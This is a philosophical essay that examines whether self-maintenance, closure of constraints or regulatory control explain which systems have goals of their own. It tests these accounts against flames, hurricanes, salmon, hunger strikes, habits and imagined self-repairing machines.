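The philosopher Georg Toepfer argued in 2012 that circular systems like the water cycle count as teleological. Mossio and Bich think this view hides a basic difference between organisms and merely physical cycles.

### The argument for an intrinsic goal

Mossio and Bich's argument that closure gives an organism a goal runs roughly as follows:

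1. An organism's activity has effects that help to maintain the conditions on which its existence depends.
2. The organism's existence therefore depends partly on the effects of its own activity.
3. This kind of circle is self-determination only if the system produces some of the constraints that make the circle possible.
4. Organisms do produce such constraints, because their constraints form a closed set.
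5. When a system determines itself, the effects of its activity help to explain why it exists, and teleology consists in explaining things by their effects.
6. The conditions of existence that an organism maintains are therefore its goal.

The claim that organisms help to maintain themselves is ordinary physiology. The requirement that a system produce its own constraints, which Mossio and Bich call self-constraint, excludes the water cycle. To defend the link between teleology and explanation by effects, they compare it to natural selection. On a common evolutionary view, hearts exist today because the hearts of earlier animals pumped blood, which helped those animals survive and reproduce. Here too an effect explains the presence of its cause, but the loop runs through many generations, whereas Mossio and Bich locate a loop within a single organism's life. They add that natural selection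 presupposes organisms that can keep themselves alive, so it cannot be the most basic source of their goals.

### From maintaining to aiming

The step from what an organism maintains to what it aims at is the least secure part of the argument. An organism's activity has many effects, such as producing the sound of a heartbeat and warming the room. Closure picks out the effects that keep the organism alive, without reference to anyone's interests. But a sceptic can accept this and still regard survival as a special kind of effect rather than a goal. Maturana and Varela took this position when they described organisms as circular systems that maintain themselves and have no purposes.

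Success and failure raise a similar difficulty. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that a self-maintaining system "must" behave in certain ways because it would otherwise cease to exist, and conclude that its conditions of existence are the norms of its activity. But this "must" only states a condition for continuing to exist. An ice cube must also stay below freezing or cease to exist, and it has not failed at anything if it melts.

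A defender can answer that the ice cube does nothing to keep itself cold, whereas an organism's activity helps determine whether it continues to exist. Mossio and colleagues say that the activity therefore has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system. This also distinguishes an organism from a thermostat, whose setting depends on whoever turned the dial. The difference is a good reason to think that if an organism has any standard of success, survival is a non-arbitrary choice of standard, but it is a weaker reason to think that the organism has one at all.

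Defenders of the organizational account can also ask what more the sceptic wants. In this theory, to call an effect an end is to say that it helps to explain why the thing that produces it exists. This does not imply that a bacterium has wishes or pictures the future, and closure shows how it can be true without any cause acting from the future. On this reading, the last step of the argument is close to a definition. Mossio and Bich think the definition is worth having because rejecting teleology altogether, as Maturana and Varela did, obscures the difference between organisms and other systems.

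But one could mark that difference with the word "closure" alone. The definition also departs from the behavioural idea of a goal, in which a system can miss its goal and then try to reach it by another route. Survival in general does not allow this, because every living organism has survived so far and a dead one cannot try again. Di Paolo's objection to autopoiesis therefore also applies to basic closure, since neither concept explains how an organism can do badly while it is still alive.

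### Functions and malfunctions

Failure is easier to find in the parts of an organism, which can stop working while the organism lives on. When Mossio and colleagues wrote, two main families of theories explained what parts are for. Dispositional theories identify a part's function with its present contribution to some capacity of the whole, but they do not easily distinguish functions from accidental benefits. Etiological theories identify the function with the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier versions of the part. Mossio and colleagues object that a heart's function would then depend entirely on its ancestry and not on what the heart does now.

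They propose that a trait has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Contribution: the trait helps to maintain the system's organization.
- Production: the trait arises and persists under constraints that this organization exerts.
- Differentiation: the system makes several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all of these conditions. It helps maintain the body by pumping blood, the body makes and maintains the heart, and the body also makes many other organs with different roles. Oxygen, food and gravity also help maintain the body, but the body does not produce them, so they are useful without having a function. A heart that no longer pumps properly is dysfunctional because the body still produces it but it no longer makes its contribution.

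"Closure" has a looser meaning in Mossio and colleagues' 2009 paper than in Montévil and Mossio's 2015 paper. The 2009 definition covers even a candle flame, which keeps itself hot enough to burn, so Mossio and colleagues needed differentiation as a separate condition to avoid giving functions to the parts of a flame. The 2015 definition already requires several constraints that depend on one another, and under it a biological function is what a constraint in a closed set does.

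A part can have a function even if the organism could live without it. Blind people survive, but in a sighted person many other activities depend on the eyes. Mossio and colleagues say that a person who loses their sight shifts to a different "regime of self-maintenance", in which they find food and move around by other means. There is no such alternative for the heart. They also distinguish primary from secondary functions by the complexity of the regime. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but where people wear glasses it may have the secondary function of holding them up. Some readers will think this account of function is too broad.

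The treatment of malfunction raises a further problem. Mossio and colleagues call a trait dysfunctional by comparing the individual with a class of similar systems in which the trait has a function. This is natural for someone who has lost their sight. But if a person's eyes have never worked, nothing in that person's own organization has ever depended on them, so the standard has to come from how other people are organized. Mossio and colleagues set out to base norms on the system's own present organization, but in this case they have to look outside it, much as etiological theorists look to the person's ancestors.

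A satisfactory theory of malfunction could explain what the heart is for and when it has failed, but it would still leave open whether the organism as a whole pursues its survival as a goal.

### Regulatory control

In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) criticizes the theory he developed with Mossio ten years earlier. Much like Di Paolo, he objects that it leaves no room for an organism to make mistakes, or to respond to threats except by replacing damaged parts. He also objects that it does not explain how an organism can maintain itself in different ways as its circumstances change.

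He traces these problems to the idea of closure. Closure describes how constraints produce and repair one another, as if each one worked whenever it had the energy and materials. But real cells break down glucose when they need energy, divide only at certain times, and make only some of their possible proteins at any moment. If every process ran whenever it could, many would interfere with one another. The biochemists Athel Cornish-Bowden and María Luz Cárdenas warned in 2020 that an organism without regulation would collapse into "a mass of unregulated reactions".

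Bich therefore adds regulatory control, which requires constraints that respond to conditions inside or outside the organism and change how its other constraints work. For example, a kinase is an enzyme that can switch metabolic enzymes on or off when a particular signal molecule is present. Such control counts as regulatory only if it helps to maintain the organism.

The way *E. coli* digests sugar illustrates the difference. The bacterium can live on glucose or lactose, but it makes large amounts of its lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. A cell that always made these enzymes could still be closed, and it would survive in many conditions. But the regulated cell shows plasticity, because it maintains itself by different means in different circumstances. It can also respond wrongly without dying. Biologists often give *E. coli* IPTG, a compound that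 triggers production of the lactose enzymes but that the cell cannot digest, so the cell uses energy to make enzymes that don't help it.

Bich connects this with a distinction Jonas drew in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves the purposes of the people in the room. According to Bich, a closed organization has a goal of its own because its activity maintains the conditions of its existence. An organism with regulatory control also pursues that goal, since it carries out its activities when it needs them and in ways that maintain it.

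If closure alone is required, a bacterium's swimming towards food and its routine replacement of worn-out molecules are purposeful in the same minimal sense, because both help keep it alive. To study a purposeful activity, Bich now asks what conditions affect the organism, what it does in response, which control constraints cause the response, which basic constraints they alter, and how the result helps maintain the organism. On this account, a bacterium acts purposefully when it adjusts its swimming to the sugar it detects, but not when a current happens to carry it to the sugar. The proposal is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity but ties regulation to particular structures that the organism produces.

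Requiring regulation also reduces the number of systems that count as having goals. Mossio and Bich had accepted that an ecosystem is teleological if its organisms and their activities form a closed set. Bich thinks ecosystems, as biologists have described them so far, do not show regulatory control, but he leaves open whether one could. He excludes whirlwinds and similar patterns more firmly, because each has at most one constraint of its own and therefore cannot regulate itself.

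Bich writes that control constraints "evaluate" alternatives and that organisms make decisions. In the simplest cases, these words suggest more than the mechanism involves. A kinase acts on an enzyme when a signal molecule is present, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold. On his account, they differ because the cell produces the kinase and the kinase helps to maintain the cell. Regulation explains how the cell can vary the means it uses to reach a goal, but the claim that the goal belongs to the cell still depends on closure.

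Saborido, a co-author of the 2009 paper, took a different view with González de Prado in 2023. According to Bich, they hold that regulation is teleological in itself, because a regulator selects among the possible states of what it regulates, and that one can see this without considering the organization the regulator belongs to. If so, a regulator in a machine would seem to qualify too, and self-maintenance would not be necessary for having a goal. Bich agrees with Jonas that such a mechanism, taken by itself, only serves goals that come from elsewhere. But this answer depends on the claim that a system has a goal of its own because it maintains itself, which a sceptic about closure already doubts.

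## Whether the condition lets in flames and storms

Requiring regulation rules out whirlwinds, but a theory that requires only self-maintenance has trouble excluding even a candle flame. The flame returns to its usual height after a draught, so it has at least the marble's kind of plasticity. Unlike the marble, it is far from equilibrium, and its own heat melts and vaporizes the wax that keeps it burning. If plasticity and self-maintenance were enough for a goal, the flame would have the goal of burning.

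Self-maintenance is only a necessary condition for having goals, so a supporter can accept that a flame meets it and still deny that the flame has goals. But the supporter then needs a further requirement to distinguish the flame from a bacterium, and that requirement explains much of what self-maintenance was supposed to explain about which systems have goals.

### Bickhard's flame and bacterium

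Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, starts from systems far from equilibrium and asks what keeps them there. Pumps can hold a bath of chemicals in this state by constantly adding fresh supplies, but the bath does nothing to keep the pumps running. A candle flame does help maintain itself, because it keeps the temperature high enough for combustion and makes the air around it rise, which brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Bickhard calls such a system "self-maintenant".

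A candle flame has only one way to keep itself going, and it goes out if the wax runs out or someone pours water on it. A bacterium has two ways. It keeps swimming while the sugar is increasing and tumbles, or turns at random, when the sugar is decreasing. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself when conditions change. To do this, it needs a way to tell the two situations apart and a way to switch between swimming and tumbling, and both must last longer than any single switch. A recursively self-maintaining system therefore has lasting parts with different jobs.

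Bickhard derives a different notion of function from each grade. A process *serves* a function for a system if it helps keep that system far from equilibrium, so the rising air already serves a function for the flame. Serving a function is relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves the parasite but harms the host. A part *has* a function if other processes in the system depend on its doing something. This notion requires the lasting parts that come with recursive self-maintenance, and it allows for failure. A kidney that has stopped filtering the blood still has that function because the rest of the body depends on its doing so.

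Bickhard begins with something as simple as a flame because he wants functions to depend on what a system is like now. Suppose molecules in the air happened to form an exact copy of a lion in a zoo. On the etiological theory, which bases functions on past natural selection, the copy's heart would have no function because the copy has no ancestors. Defenders of the theory usually accept this consequence. Bickhard objects that the past can affect the future only through the present, and the two lions are the same at present, so a function that only one of them has can make no causal difference. Whether a flame keeps burning does make a causal difference. But if history is irrelevant, anything whose present activity has the right form must count as having functions. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) keeps the thermodynamic starting point and again derives both function and representation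 from it.

The two grades also differ in what can go wrong. Any self-maintaining process succeeds only in certain conditions, which Bickhard calls its dynamic presuppositions. A candle flame presupposes oxygen and wax, and it goes out when either is missing. A bacterium swimming in a straight line presupposes more sugar ahead, but when there is less, it can tumble and try again. It can therefore do the wrong thing and survive, which Di Paolo thought autopoiesis alone could not explain.

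Representation requires more than the bacterium has. In a bacterium, each detected condition triggers one response. An animal can usually do several things in the same situation, so it needs some internal indication of which actions are available. When a frog sees a small moving shape, its visual system may indicate that it can flick out its tongue and eat. This indication is false if there is no fly in the right place. Bickhard takes the indication's content to be the conditions under which the action would succeed, so the frog doesn't need an inner symbol that stands for a fly.

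He offers this as an alternative to theories on which an inner state represents whatever it corresponds to. He argues that those theories allow only two possibilities, because the correspondence either exists or does not. A theory of representation has to allow three, since a representation can be correct, incorrect or absent.

Someone who wants to exclude the flame could use these grades to argue that its processes serve functions but it has no goals, because goals begin with recursive self-maintenance. This fits the older idea that a goal-directed system tries another route when the first one fails. It also means that self-maintenance alone does not distinguish the bacterium from the flame.

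### Cells, cities and species

Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, describe the relevant systems as "autonomous". An autonomous system holds together as a unit at least partly through its own work. A rock does no such work, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks. Splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually kills it, because the processes that held it together stop.

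Feedback alone isn't enough for a system to have genuine goals. When a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, the squeal helps sustain itself, but the amplifier supplies nearly all the energy. A cell, by contrast, has its own machinery for turning energy into useful forms and responding to disturbances.

Christensen and Bickhard find norms in the way an autonomous system's processes depend on one another. Suppose a system consists of three processes, each of which needs the output of the other two. Given a suitable environment, each can run only while the other two stay within certain ranges. The basic kind of dysfunction is a failure to meet such a requirement. If the heart stops, the cells no longer get the supplies they need, and since every other process depends on the cells, the animal dies. Mild short-sightedness affects fewer processes, and a monkey may make up for it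 by listening more carefully and watching the rest of its group. The account can therefore rank failures by how much they matter to the animal now, which the etiological theory doesn't do.

Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as autonomous. A species holds together through reproduction, and a city helps create the conditions it needs to continue. If autonomy were enough for intrinsic goals, a city would have goals of its own in addition to those of its inhabitants. Some people would accept that, but these cases show that a requirement can exclude a squealing loudspeaker and still include much more than organisms.

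### Leaking hoses and panic attacks

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that all theories in this family attribute functions to too many things. His objection also applies to goals, since a theorist who says that a part has a function because it helps a system persist is treating persistence as that system's goal.

Two of his examples come from Christopher Boorse, who used them in 1976 against an earlier theory by Larry Wright. A gas hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but knocking them out is not its function. Obesity can likewise make a person less active, which helps keep the person obese, but nobody thinks causing inactivity is its function.

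Garson then considers three attempts to exclude such cases. In 1998 Gerhard Schlosser required that a system be able to bring about its own persistence by different routes in different circumstances. This excludes the hose, which can only leak gas, but admits the mimic octopus, which can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. Garson offers panic disorder as a counterexample. Someone feels light-headed in a yoga posture and takes it for the start of a heart attack. Fear makes them notice more sensations, which frighten them further until they have a full panic attack. Afterwards they watch their body more closely, so they notice more alarming sensations. They also avoid the posture, so they never learn that it is harmless. The disorder keeps itself going in at least two ways, but clinicians regard it as a dysfunction.

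Mossio and colleagues relied on differentiation to exclude such cases, and Garson grants that it probably excludes candle flames. But he thinks panic disorder meets this requirement, because the watchfulness, the false beliefs and the attacks each make a different contribution. In 2001 Peter McLaughlin required that the activity benefit the system, which excludes a hose because nothing can benefit it. Garson replies that McLaughlin does not explain what it means for a system to have a good, and suspects that any careful explanation would go beyond what a naturalistic theory can use.

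Panic disorder is a better counterexample to Schlosser's requirement than to Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance. Watchfulness and avoidance follow an attack, but nothing in the disorder, as Garson describes it, detects that attacks are becoming rarer and switches to another way of producing them. Garson's remarks about tumours point to this difference. He accepts that parts of a tumour have functions, even though they harm the patient, because cancer cells vary, undergo selection and develop resistance to treatment. If panic disorder adapted to new therapies in the same way, he would be inclined to say that its parts had functions too.

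Garson replies to the objection that the dispute is just a clash of intuitions about a word. He says that his opponents also rely on intuitions when they exclude hoses and flames, and that his example comes from medicine, not science fiction. His reply is fair for functions, because doctors have a settled practice of calling panic disorder a dysfunction, but they have no such practice for deciding which systems have goals of their own.

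### Which system counts

Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, sets out two replies for the organizational account. One uses the rule that closure belongs only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. Panic disorder depends on a brain, a heart and lungs, so it is at most part of a closed system. Rider compares the disorder to billiard balls that keep colliding on a frictionless table, where the motion sustains itself but does not make or repair the balls.

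Garson had considered a similar restriction, limiting functions to parts that help the whole organism. He thought theorists who also attribute functions to the parts of ecosystems could not adopt it. The largest-set rule avoids this objection because it does not mention organisms. But if an ecosystem is closed, the organisms in it are only parts of a larger closed set, and by the same rule they would have no closure of their own. Mossio and Bich hold that a multicellular organism and its cells both realize closure, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the rule. Montévil and Mossio describe a "tendency to closure" that comes in degrees. This would ease the problem, but intrinsic goals would then presumably come in degrees too.

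Rider's other reply appeals to regulation. The senses and nervous system normally prepare the body for real danger. In panic disorder they do so when there is none, so they are working badly by the standards of the body they regulate. This agrees with the clinical judgement, but it assumes that the person is the system that sets the standard. Someone who thought the panic disorder had its own norms would say it was working well. The reply from regulation therefore depends on the reply about the largest closed set.

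Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, links counterexamples of this kind to the doubtful inference from a system's conditions of existence to its norms. If that inference were sound, it would follow that a panic disorder ought to keep its sufferer watchful, since it might otherwise fade. He suggests that the theorists might do better to stipulate a link between organization and norms, though he thinks this needs more work. A stipulation could easily exclude panic disorder, but it would give a sceptic no new reason to think that organisms have norms.

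### Autocatalytic sets

In an autocatalytic set, each kind of molecule forms with the help of a catalyst from the set. As long as raw materials arrive, the set can replace members that break down. Garcia-Valdecasas (2022), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis but no goals. Maturana and Varela would have disagreed, because an autocatalytic set needs a container that it doesn't make.

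The example is a bigger problem for closure of constraints, whose definition does not mention a boundary. Suppose molecule X catalyses the production of Y, and Y catalyses the production of X. Each is a constraint, because it affects a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, and each depends directly on the other. Two kinds of molecule in a flask would satisfy the definition and, if closure is enough, would have an intrinsic goal.

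Mossio and Bich reply that they know of no clear chemical example outside theoretical and computer models. They expect that only a complex network could control the flow of energy well enough to keep itself going, and that any such network would be on the edge of being alive. This may be true of networks that could really exist, but the definition doesn't require complexity.

Garcia-Valdecasas also argues that organizational theories cannot identify an ultimate beneficiary, the thing whose good all the activity serves. Heart and lungs maintain each other, and on these theories they do so for the good of the organization as a whole. But the two catalysts also form an organization, and it sounds odd to say that anything is good for it.

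He also argues that self-organizing processes use up energy and materials as fast as they can, and so tend to destroy the conditions they depend on. A candle flame fits this description, since it burns up the wax that fuels it. A bacterium also eats the sugar around it, but it can move elsewhere or change what it makes when food is short. This objection therefore has less force against theories that require regulation.

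Garcia-Valdecasas prefers teleodynamics, a theory in which self-organizing processes are linked so that each limits the others. In the usual illustration, an autocatalytic set also produces molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell keeps the catalysts together but shuts out their raw materials, so the reaction stops before it has used everything up. If the shell later breaks where there are more raw materials, the reaction starts again and makes a new shell. This is still self-maintenance, but of a stricter kind than the flame's, because the system limits the process that would otherwise exhaust its supplies.

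### Convection cells and hurricanes

Oil heated evenly from below in a shallow pan may form a regular pattern of cells, in which hot oil rises in the middle and cooler oil sinks at the edges. In a hurricane, warm, moist air rises from the sea, its water vapour condenses, and the heat this releases makes the air rise faster. This lowers the pressure at the surface, which draws in more moist air. Physicists call such far-from-equilibrium patterns dissipative structures.

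It is unsettled whether flames and storms constrain themselves. A hurricane's spiral shape seems to direct the air that passes through it, and the moving air maintains the shape. The shape may last for days, while any particular body of air is soon gone. But the shape is only an arrangement of moving air, not a separate structure like the wall of a blood vessel. Much of what determines it, such as the warmth of the sea and the rotation of the Earth, is there whether or not a hurricane forms. Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree, and they leave the matter to future research. They accept that if self-constraint does exist outside biology, teleology exists there too.

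Requiring several distinct constraints that depend on one another would exclude hurricanes if each hurricane has only one constraint, even if hurricanes do constrain themselves. But whether a hurricane has only one depends on how its constraints are counted. A meteorologist distinguishes the inflow near the sea, the wall of cloud around the eye and the outflow at the top, and none of these would last long without the others. A defender of closure can answer that they are parts of a single current, as rain and rivers are stages of a single cycle, and that none of them builds another as a ribosome builds an enzyme. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about which description of the storm is right.

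Requiring regulation excludes storms more securely. A hurricane stirs up cold water from below and cools the sea that feeds it, so it weakens if it stays in one place. It may drift towards warmer water, but nothing in it detects the cooling and steers it there.

### A model instead of a definition

Rider's main proposal is to treat closure of constraints as a model built for generality, instead of a definition that counterexamples could refute. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a scientific model cannot be fully general, realistic and precise at once. Rider thinks closure is somewhat like Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which helped people understand real engines though it was never a plan for building one. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and it should be judged by whether it guides research.

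Rider's examples include a study of how breast tissue takes shape. Cells in a three-dimensional culture push on their neighbours, divide, move and die. They also rearrange the fibres around them, which affects other cells. Thinking of these influences as constraints helps researchers decide which ones to add, remove or alter in the dish.

This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biology, but it does little to support the self-maintenance condition. A model that fits both bacteria and panic disorder could still be useful in a laboratory. But the condition is supposed to distinguish systems that have their own goals from systems that don't, so a wrong classification counts against it. Rider also acknowledges that the organizational theorists mean to describe the real causal structure of living things, and Mossio and Bich present it as a fact that organisms are teleological.

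### Which version excludes what

The table compares six systems. A system counts as plastic here if it reaches the same end by different means or from different starting points.

| System | Plasticity | Bare self-maintenance | Closure of constraints | Recursive self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes, from different starting points | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, by different means | No | No | No |
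| Candle flame | Yes, from different starting points | Yes | No | No |
| Hurricane | Yes, from different starting points | Yes | Probably not, depending on how one counts constraints | No |
| Autocatalytic set | Yes, from different starting amounts | Yes, while raw materials last | Yes, at least in models | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, by different means | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring only self-maintenance excludes the marble and the thermostat but lets in flames and hurricanes, which meet the condition as fully as bacteria do. One could accept that they all have goals, but the word "goal" would then only distinguish things that keep themselves going from things that don't.

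Closure also excludes the flame, and it excludes the hurricane if the hurricane has only one constraint. But a pair of catalysts still satisfies closure, and whether a system has goals now depends on how an observer divides it into constraints. The self-maintenance condition was meant to avoid this kind of dependence on an observer.

Recursive self-maintenance excludes everything in the table except the bacterium, but it places no condition on where the ability to switch came from. In many older gas boilers, a small pilot flame heats a device that generates an electric current, which holds open the flame's gas valve. If an engineer adds a second valve that opens a bottle of propane when the mains gas fails, the flame and its valves can switch between two ways of keeping the flame lit, so they seem to be recursively self-maintaining. But the engineer decided that the flame should stay lit,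 so this goal looks extrinsic. Closure excludes the boiler because the flame does not make or repair the valves.

Bich's later theory requires both closure and regulation, so it excludes the boiler as well as the other nonliving cases. But it would also exclude a very simple cell that made all its own parts and had only one way of living. Such a cell would be alive, and would die if its activity stopped, but because it could not adjust what it did to its needs, it would not pursue any goal under this theory. Some of the earliest cells may have been like this.

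## Whether every goal must serve the system's own survival

A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water. It swims upstream on stored fat and muscle, finds ways past rapids, spawns, and usually dies within weeks. The journey looks like a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, but reaching the goal does not help the salmon survive. The salmon is still a self-maintaining system, because its body repairs and regulates itself during the journey.

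The self-maintenance condition can therefore mean two things. On the per-goal reading, a system has a particular goal only if pursuing it helps keep the system in existence. On the whole-system reading, only a system that maintains itself can have goals, but its goals can be about anything. The per-goal reading implies the whole-system reading, since any system with a goal would be doing something to maintain itself. The whole-system reading does not imply the per-goal reading, so the salmon could be a counterexample to the per-goal reading alone.

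Mossio and Bich come close to the per-goal reading when they identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its existence. Bich's later theory stays close to it, because it counts control as regulatory only if it helps maintain the organism.

### Reproduction and sacrifice

A defender of the per-goal reading can say that the reading applies to kinds of behaviour, not single acts. A rabbit that runs from a fox into the path of a car has not helped itself, but running from foxes usually keeps rabbits alive. This reply accounts for accidents like the rabbit's, but not for the salmon's spawning run, which kills nearly every fish that completes it.

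Saborido, Mossio and Moreno offered a better reply in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (2011), which defends the organizational theory of functions. Ovaries seem to be a problem for the theory because they contribute to the existence of a different animal, whereas a heart helps to maintain the body that produces it. They argue that parent and offspring belong to a single self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either, since the parent's body produces an egg that grows into a body organized in the same way, which produces eggs in turn. The ovaries help to maintain this longer-lasting organization.

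This view is most natural for a bacterium, which divides in two and leaves no parent behind. In salmon, the dependence seems to run only one way, because the mother's body maintains her ovaries but her offspring never do anything for her. A defender can answer that bodies also persist by replacing their parts. For example, a ribosome helps to make new enzymes rather than restoring the old ones, and the cell continues to exist.

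The reply may well explain what ovaries are for, but it explains goals less well. If the lineage maintains itself, spawning would seem to be the lineage's goal, and the salmon would contribute to it as a heart contributes to a body. But it is the salmon that finds another way round when a rockfall blocks the stream. A lineage has no senses and no means of changing course, so it would fail Bich's requirement of regulatory control. The reply also brings back a loop that runs through many generations, although organizational theorists had set out to find one within a single life.

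Self-sacrifice raises the same problem for animals without offspring. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its barbed sting in the skin and dies. Most workers never reproduce, so a defender of the survival condition has to appeal to the survival of the colony. That appeal doesn't cover a person who drowns while trying to save a stranger's child, because the act preserves neither the person's lineage nor a colony.

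### Hunger strikes

In a hunger strike, the conflict with survival is deliberate. A prisoner refuses food until the government meets a demand. She may drink salted water to last longer and smuggle out letters to win support. Her means vary with circumstances while the end stays the same, as plasticity requires. Ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike in 1981.

A defender can point out that a hunger striker does not usually aim at death. She wants the government to give way and hopes to be alive when it does. But her goal still does not promote her survival, and she has put it ahead of staying alive.

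Another answer is that the ability to make plans and keep commitments generally helps people survive, even though she is using it in a way that endangers her. This answer may explain why people have the ability, but it moves the requirement from the goal to the ability that produced it, and that ability can produce goals of any kind. Someone who gives this answer has in effect replaced the per-goal reading with something close to the whole-system reading.

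She might also be maintaining something other than her body, such as her identity as a person who stands by her cause. This idea needs an account of what such an identity is and how someone's actions could maintain it.

### Habits as a self-sustaining network

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from a single habit. Each time a person does something in a familiar way, the nerve connections and muscles involved change in ways that make it easier to repeat. People also arrange their surroundings to suit their habits. Barandiaran and Rama compare this with a river that deepens its own bed, and they think a lone habit is more like a parasite than a subject.

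A web of habits is different, in their view, because the habits depend on one another. Someone who cooks for friends relies on habits of walking, shopping and using a kitchen, and the friendships give them reasons to keep cooking. Each habit can strengthen or weaken the rest, so the web needs certain conditions to continue, much as a body needs food and a suitable temperature. The idea comes from *Sensorimotor Life* (2017) by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran. Barandiaran and Rama link it to closure of constraints. Nerve connections channel what a person does, which in turn builds and maintains those connections.

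This is a promising account of harmful habits. Smoking damages the lungs but may also help sustain a smoker's work breaks and some of their friendships, so it could be bad by the standards of the body but good by those of the web of habits. Compulsive gambling is more likely to be bad by both, since it crowds out the gambler's other activities. The account can also explain what is wrong with panic disorder, which sustains itself while steadily reducing what the sufferer can do.

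Barandiaran and Rama arrange goals in levels, with the self-maintenance of the whole web at the top and more specific goals below it as means. Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can look for the drink in the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café. If all of these fail, the guest must find another way to feel at ease among friends, which was the point of the drink. The guest doesn't have the top goal in mind as a further aim, but each lower goal is still a means to keeping the web going. This preserves a form of the per-goal reading in which the web is what has to survive.

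Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a mistake infants make between about eight and twelve months of age. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more persistent, and infants do better if they stand for the trials at B instead of sitting. Barandiaran and Rama take the error to be a conflict between a movement that repetition has strengthened and the goal of getting the toy. They mention that infants look more at other people just after a wrong search, which suggests that the result surprised the infants.

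The example shows how an infant can fail at something without any danger to its life, which is hard to explain on an account based on bodily survival. The effects of repetition and posture also fit the idea that habits compete with other goals. But the experiments do not test whether a web of habits has norms of its own. A theorist could accept all the findings on movement and memory and still deny that the infant's goals depend on maintaining such a web.

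*Living systems* identifies a gap in the enactive philosopher Evan Thompson's closely related theory. Thompson uses "autonomy" both for governing oneself and for a circular organization in which processes depend on one another. Self-government involves norms, but the definition of circular organization does not mention them. Showing that habits are organized in this way therefore does not show that they set a standard for anyone. The argument from closure requires the same difficult step from maintaining to aiming.

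The hunger striker also remains a problem, because if she dies, her web of habits ends with her body. A defender might say that she keeps the web coherent, since giving in would betray most of what she has lived for. But coherence is different from continued existence, and if dying for a cause counts as self-maintenance, it is hard to think of a goal that wouldn't count.

The per-goal reading is therefore either false or close to empty. The whole-system reading is consistent with all these cases, because salmon, bees, prisoners and smokers are all living systems that maintain themselves. But the cases weaken the argument for connecting goals with self-maintenance, which was that sugar is good for a bacterium because it keeps the bacterium in existence. If a goal can be unconnected with survival, or opposed to it, supporters of the whole-system reading need another reason why only self-maintaining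 systems can have goals.

### A planner that nothing can damage

A system that seems to have goals but does not maintain itself would test the whole-system reading. An example would be a machine whose parts never wear out and whose power never fails. Its makers have left it on an island, where it tends a garden. It has learned which soils suit which plants, digs channels before a drought, and tries another remedy when one fails. Nothing can damage the machine, so nothing it does helps keep it in existence. On the whole-system reading, it has no goals of its own.

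This conclusion is harder to accept about the planner than about a bacterium with everlasting parts, because the planner compares possible futures and gives up a smaller benefit now for a larger one later, as people do when they want something.

A defender can reply that nothing is at stake for the planner, because it will be just as safe if every plant dies. It is true that the planner's existence is not at stake. But the hunger striker has something at stake besides her existence, and a critic will ask why the planner could not. The defender needs a reason to think that nothing can be at stake for a system unless its survival is, and the planner example does not provide one.

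The defender can also say that the garden is the makers' goal. But if the makers never thought about gardens and built in only a general tendency to look for patterns and influence them, the planner's interest in plants would have come from what it found on the island. The defender could still trace this interest to the built-in tendency, but people's basic tendencies also come from processes they did not choose.

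A more cautious answer is that people's reactions to imaginary machines are not good evidence, because people see striving too readily. This is fair, but it counts equally against Jonas's appeal to experience.

### A patient on life support

A less fanciful case is a woman who can move only her eyes and depends on a ventilator, a feeding tube and a dialysis machine. She is writing a memoir with an eye-tracker and wants to finish it. Machines and nurses do much of what her body once did to keep her alive, but her wish to finish the memoir is as much her own as it ever was.

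A defender of the whole-system reading can answer that a patient on life support is still a self-maintaining system. Her cells make their own proteins, her blood vessels repair themselves and her immune system fights infection. The machines supply oxygen and food and remove waste, but they do not build her tissues. This answer is correct, so no ordinary patient on life support is a counterexample to the whole-system reading.

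The case counts against a version of the reading on which a system's goals are its own only to the extent that it maintains itself. On that version, her wish would become slightly less her own with each new machine. A defender would do better to say that a system's goals are fully its own as long as it still maintains itself in the relevant way.

Suppose tiny machines gradually take over the repair of her cells too, while her brain works as before. At some point she would stop meeting the condition, and the wish to finish the memoir would no longer be a goal of her own. She would notice no change and carry on writing. A defender who accepts the network of habits can avoid this result, because her thinking and writing would still strengthen the patterns that make them possible. A defender who insists on bodily self-production must either accept the result or reject the example as too unrealistic.

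### Two machines that behave alike

Two robots sort shells by colour on a beach. They have identical programs and training, and someone watching could not tell them apart. When a wave scatters the shells, each robot starts again, and if one of its arms jams, it uses the other. The only difference is that one robot continually rebuilds its worn circuits and joints from a store of raw materials, while the other is made of parts that will last a century without repair.

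If only self-maintaining systems have goals, then at most the self-repairing robot has the goal of sorting shells. But its repairs don't help explain why it picks up a white shell rather than a grey one, and the explanation of each movement is the same for both robots.

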